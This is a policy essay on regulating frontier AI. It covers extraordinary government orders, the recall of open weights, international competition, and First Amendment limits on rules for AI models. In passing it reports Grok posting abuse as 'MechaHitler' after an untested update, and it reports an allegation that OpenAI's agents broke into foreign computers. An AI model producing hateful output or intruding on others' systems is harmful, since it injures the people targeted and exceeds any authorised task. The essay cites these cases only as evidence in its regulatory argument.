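The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) lists three signs that a government intervention is extraordinary. It acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these signs should have a stronger justification. The order against Fable a few weeks later arguably had all three. Precaution on its own is normal in a dangerous industry. Nuclear regulators, for example, don't wait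 for a meltdown, but Congress adopted nuclear licensing by ordinary legislation and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

Resilience also shifts costs from developers to potential victims. Suppose a developer could block a type of attack with a $10 million filter, or 100,000 schools and clinics could each spend $1,000 to protect themselves, for a total of $100 million. The larger sum is worth spending when attackers could easily use another model, but the developer should still take the cheaper precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that resilience depends on many agencies working well together, which the US government often fails to manage.

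The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* ridicules the prediction that companies will adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. It cites an untested update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The episode shows that a large company will release an untested system to millions of people. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or power plants, which the prediction mainly concerned.

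### Products with almost unlimited uses

Regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, but they cannot assess a frontier model one use at a time, because nobody can list all its uses. The same model can plan a lesson, write software or draft a fraudulent email. Fraud is especially hard to prevent within the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, because the thief's own software combines harmless-looking steps into an attack.

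Writing a rule for each use of AI is also difficult. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill to mean that a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

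The worst dangers of frontier AI come from a small number of abilities, so a regulator can check whether a model helps people make a pathogen without first weighing its benefits, such as help with lesson plans. This approach works for weapons but does little about fraud, which relies on abilities that ordinary users need every day.

Of the regulatory tools used in older industries, sale restrictions carry over least well to frontier AI. A pharmacist can rely on a prescription because a doctor has examined the patient, but an AI developer cannot examine the motives of hundreds of millions of customers, nearly all of whom have a good reason to use the product. Restrictions remain practical for narrow abilities such as advanced hacking, where few people need full access and the developer can check who they are.

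### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could cut off every Fable customer on the day the government's order arrived, but no one could do that with a model whose weights thousands of people had downloaded. If a flaw causes $10 million of harm a month, a developer that withdraws a hosted model after one month limits the loss to $10 million. If people keep using downloaded copies for two years, the loss is $240 million, unless someone finds another defense.

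Other dangerous products are difficult to recall too. A gun can work for a century after its sale, and Congress still lets companies sell guns. But a gun maker must produce each gun, whereas anyone can copy a model with published weights at almost no cost. Supporters of publishing weights argue that the benefits spread just as easily. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 100 companies signed an open letter from Nvidia's chief executive urging Washington not to restrict such models. Nvidia has a financial interest in these models because it sells the chips that run them, but outside researchers do need access to study how models fail.

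Once a developer publishes a model's weights, sale restrictions no longer work because the developer cannot control who uses the model. Orders to suspend or withdraw it also become far less effective. Liability and fines lose less of their effect because they can still influence the decision to publish, provided that victims or officials can later identify the model.

### Competition between countries

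A country that slows its own developers may let another country take the lead. The American debate often combines this worry with the opposite one, that AI is developing too fast. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. The Internet Governance Project calls it incoherent to seek such cooperation while denying China advanced chips. The two policies are in tension, but governments have often restricted a rival's technology while negotiating with it, as the United States did with the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

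Narayanan and Kapoor argue that accidents give each country its own reason to regulate. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, because a careless country would suffer most of the damage from its own plants. The comparison with nuclear power fits a faulty medical chatbot, but AI agents can break into foreign computers, as California alleges OpenAI's did. Their argument also excludes deliberate attacks on other countries.

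Drug regulation is a more hopeful precedent. European countries once had looser approval rules than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe then tightened its rules and American standards did not fall to match. This may be partly because drug rules apply wherever a company sells, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its laboratory abroad. The EU's AI Act uses the same principle. A country with a large market can set conditions for foreign developers as well as its own, but those conditions do not stop people from downloading free models or foreign armies from building their own.

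International competition weakens production limits more than it weakens reviews, fines or damages. A 30-day review delays a product's release, but the developer can continue its research. A cap on training stops the research itself, while rivals not subject to the cap continue theirs. Fines and damages cost the developer money but usually delay its work much less.

### Restricting models and restricting speech

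The First Amendment limits the US government's power to control speech, and language models produce text. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that it protects their output because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should respond. EFF, a digital-rights group, makes a related objection to export controls on AI models, based on 1990s lawsuits over encryption that helped establish that computer code is speech.

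Those cases do not settle the matter. In one of them, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish an encryption program. An appeals court agreed that source code, which programmers write and read, can be speech, but it left open the status of code meant only for machines. The court later withdrew the decision, so it is not binding precedent. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the Constitution probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Early in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the federal judge was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

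Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a system for approving models even if development is partly speech, as long as it has proper procedural safeguards. They think Congress would have to pass a law first, and worry that agencies make rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Secrecy rules for research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That is a serious problem for the draft treaty's limits on research into more efficient training.

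Laws that make developers publish information raise a different issue, because forcing a company to speak can also violate the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts have usually been lenient when a business must disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its products, but have become stricter when the law demands an opinion. The Ninth Circuit blocked California laws that made online companies report on how they handle hate speech and on the risks their services pose to children.

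xAI is testing these limits in a suit against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law but warned that xAI might eventually win, and the company appealed. SB 53 could be more vulnerable, because writing a framework for catastrophic risk takes more judgment than listing data sources. But SB 53 requires a developer to describe its own plan, not to adopt a particular view of the danger.

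Under the frontier AI laws now in force, civil penalties are the most vulnerable to legal challenge. If courts struck down SB 53's duty to publish a framework, California could no longer fine a developer for violating that duty. Rules about conduct are much safer because a state can require a secure sandbox, or sue over a break-in, without telling anyone what to say.
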